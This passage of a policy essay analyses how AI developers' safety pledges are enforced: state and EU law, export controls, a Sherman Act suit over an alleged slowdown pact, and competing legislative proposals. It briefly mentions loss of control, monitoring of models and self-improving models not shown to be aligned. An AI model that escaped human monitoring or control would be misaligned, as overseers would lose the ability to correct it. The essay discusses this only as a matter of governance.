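It is unclear how much of this applies to the safety pledges, because companies can keep the framework they write to comply with the law separate from their own policy. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. It covers cyber offense, weapons, harmful manipulation, loss of control, security and incident response, but includes only the "relevant parts" of the Preparedness Framework. If the act requires OpenAI to follow only the new document, the company could depart from the rest of its pledge without breaching that requirement.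 It would still have to avoid misleading the public, because the act also covers false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic's separate compliance framework raises the same problem.

The fines are also small. If one unit in the two-developer example is worth $1 billion, the expected penalty needed under high pressure is about $2 billion. California would have to prove more than 2,000 violations at the maximum rate to reach that amount. The embarrassment of a lawsuit, or the evidence it would give investors, may deter companies more than the fines.

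The European Union can impose much larger fines. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the underlying AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks whether or not they sign the code. Signatories write a safety framework and agree to proceed only if they judge the remaining risks acceptable. A company that invoked a suspension clause would still have to justify the remaining risk. But the company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and it might argue that a rival's unguarded model justified changing them.

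Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, which is 1.5 on the same scale. If a fine of that size were certain, it would close about three quarters of the gap, but it is not certain.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, broadly follows the Californian approach. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so the act also relies mainly on disclosure. A state law of this kind, including Illinois' SB 315, would set a minimum for a pledge that the developer could not lower by itself only if it required particular safeguards, rather than just compliance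 with what the company has written.

The US government has also intervened without a law written for AI. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. These episodes show that the government can stop a release quickly, but they do little to sustain a pledge, because developers cannot predict when officials will act, and whether a company has kept its word may not affect their decision.

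### Restraint as a possible antitrust violation

Antitrust law could work against the pledges by penalizing developers for holding back together. On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, in violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages.

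The plaintiffs treat Amodei's first essay on pacing the frontier as an offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance. They have no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, Amodei had written that the government would need to grant a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. To the plaintiffs, these statements show that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

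Altman's promise to match Anthropic was about evaluators, not speed, so it is weak evidence of a deal to slow down. A later remark by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, may be more useful to the plaintiffs. According to Stan, he confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that the companies agreed on a pace, not just that they worked together on safety.

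The court seems not to have ruled by early December on whether the companies made an illegal agreement. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026). Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that the judge had denied the request to separate.

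The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but they object to companies deciding together to do so (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). This distinction permits a safety pledge that a developer writes alone, even if the pledge depends on what rivals do. American courts generally don't treat parallel conduct as an agreement merely because each firm watches the others and expects them to respond. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement.

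A trigger strategy works in the same way as tacit collusion, in which firms fix prices without talking. The law tolerates such collusion mainly because the firms have made no agreement. A pledge is more likely to hold if developers share an understanding of what counts as a breach, how long retaliation will last and in what order they will return to the pledge. But discussing those terms could turn lawful parallel conduct into evidence of an agreement. The sugar refiners kept their arrangement going by meeting to interpret its rules, and in 1936 the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against many of their practices.

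The antitrust risk also depends on what a pledge restricts. OpenAI's clause covers safeguards, which a developer can usually keep without limiting how much it sells. Anthropic commits to delay if all its rivals have strong safety measures. That commitment concerns when it will release models, which is closer to a limit on output. Plaintiffs could describe it as a standing offer to its rivals. Anthropic could answer that it owes the delay under its own policy and that no rival has promised anything in return.

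Officials have mostly said safety work needs no antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to a legal analysis published by Mondaq. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division before him, said the law already allows legitimate collaboration on safety and security.

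The Justice Department is reportedly considering new antitrust guidance. One model is a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyber threats. By analogy, AI developers could probably warn each other about attacks or test each other's models. The statement did not cover competitors' output or strategic plans, so it is much less help to companies that want to discuss the timing of a training run. These companies could ask the department to review a specific plan under its existing business-review process. But guidance only describes how an agency intends to use its discretion, and private plaintiffs can still sue.

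Even a modest legal risk can matter to a pledge that barely holds. The pledge in the two-developer example would be at its breaking point if the risk of an antitrust suit reduced the payoff of each developer that keeps its pledge by 0.66 per period, while one that relaxed escaped the risk. The limit is the same for business lost to an outsider. The legal risk of a unilateral pledge probably reduces the payoff by much less than 0.66, and that of a joint limit on training might reduce it by more.

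Other plaintiffs want the courts to stop development. A group of nonprofits has sued five AI developers under California's law on unfair business practices, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight states want an order against self-improving models that the company cannot show to be aligned with human values. Such an order would be full outside enforcement, and it would protect a developer from the charge that it had slowed down by private agreement. But the actions by Florida and the eight states name only OpenAI, so an order in either would leave its competitors free to continue.

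### The dispute over legislation

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported Amodei's warning on 30 November that big tech should not be trusted to regulate itself. The best reason for his position is that only a law can bind a developer that has made no pledge, and if even one such developer is careless, all the others may relax their pledges.

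Under Amodei's proposal, companies would have to assess risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test models, and the government could block training or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency could lengthen that period. Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas. According to thezvi, he also opposes weakening liability for harm because he thinks neither liability nor regulation is enough on its own.

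OpenAI published a different plan the same day. Under it, developers would agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities and would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed common limits without specifying where the first should be or when it should apply (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*).

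The plan does not specify who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed a limit, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out. The developers would therefore have to enforce it themselves using the proposed measure, perplexity, which Pachocki conceded is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. A shared cap on capability is also close to what the antitrust plaintiffs object to, because competitors would be agreeing not to build certain products. The two plans could still be combined if a law adopted the limits developers had proposed. Amodei called the perplexity measure a step toward a common yardstick.

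Sacks argues that the leading companies can slow down without anyone else. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and do so, saying that they are the frontier and that, by their own account, their lead is growing. He added that customers already avoid unpredictable models and that a damaging cyberattack would expose a developer to huge product-liability claims. If he is right, careful development may pay for itself, and a developer gains less by relaxing alone than it does in the example.

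Sacks's argument is weaker on how the two leaders should deal with each other. Even if nobody else is close, Anthropic and OpenAI still face the two-developer problem, and either could gain by continuing while the other slowed. Sacks told them not to form a cartel, but in the same post he said the easiest solution was "for you to agree not to build it". Five days later, the consumers went to court over an agreement of that kind.

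After Amodei's November essay, Sacks wrote that "the regulatory capture could not be more obvious", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He meant that Anthropic wanted rules that would burden its competitors more than itself. His most specific complaint, according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, is that Anthropic's lobbyists want the rules to cover models trained with 10²⁵ operations. Current frontier models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times more, by the newspaper's estimate. A startup that adapted a smaller open model might then face the same rules as Anthropic.

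That is a reasonable objection to the threshold, but it is less persuasive against legislation as such, since Congress could choose a higher number or add a revenue test like California's. Anthropic points to exemptions for smaller developers in bills it has supported. But the company's lobbying does differ from Amodei's essays. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, acknowledged in October that a leaked draft bill left out some ideas, such as those on pacing, because the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, took the modest draft as a very bad sign because it showed what Anthropic was prepared to ask for.

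Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, which makes a federal law more likely, but President Trump has opposed broad restrictions. Developers will probably have to rely on their own pledges and a few state laws for some time.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that a domestic law would be enough. Lifland writes for the group that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so international coordination is "likely required". The group estimates from its model that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and they depend on the group's view of how fast automated research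 would advance. If safety does need years of slowdown, a law that binds only American companies would use up their lead long before the work was finished.

Lifland would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China was determined to race regardless, American developers would restart and go as slowly as they could without losing. This plan also depends on what a rival does. No authority stands above the two governments, so each would need to see whether the other was holding back and to believe that the other would race if it stopped holding back itself.
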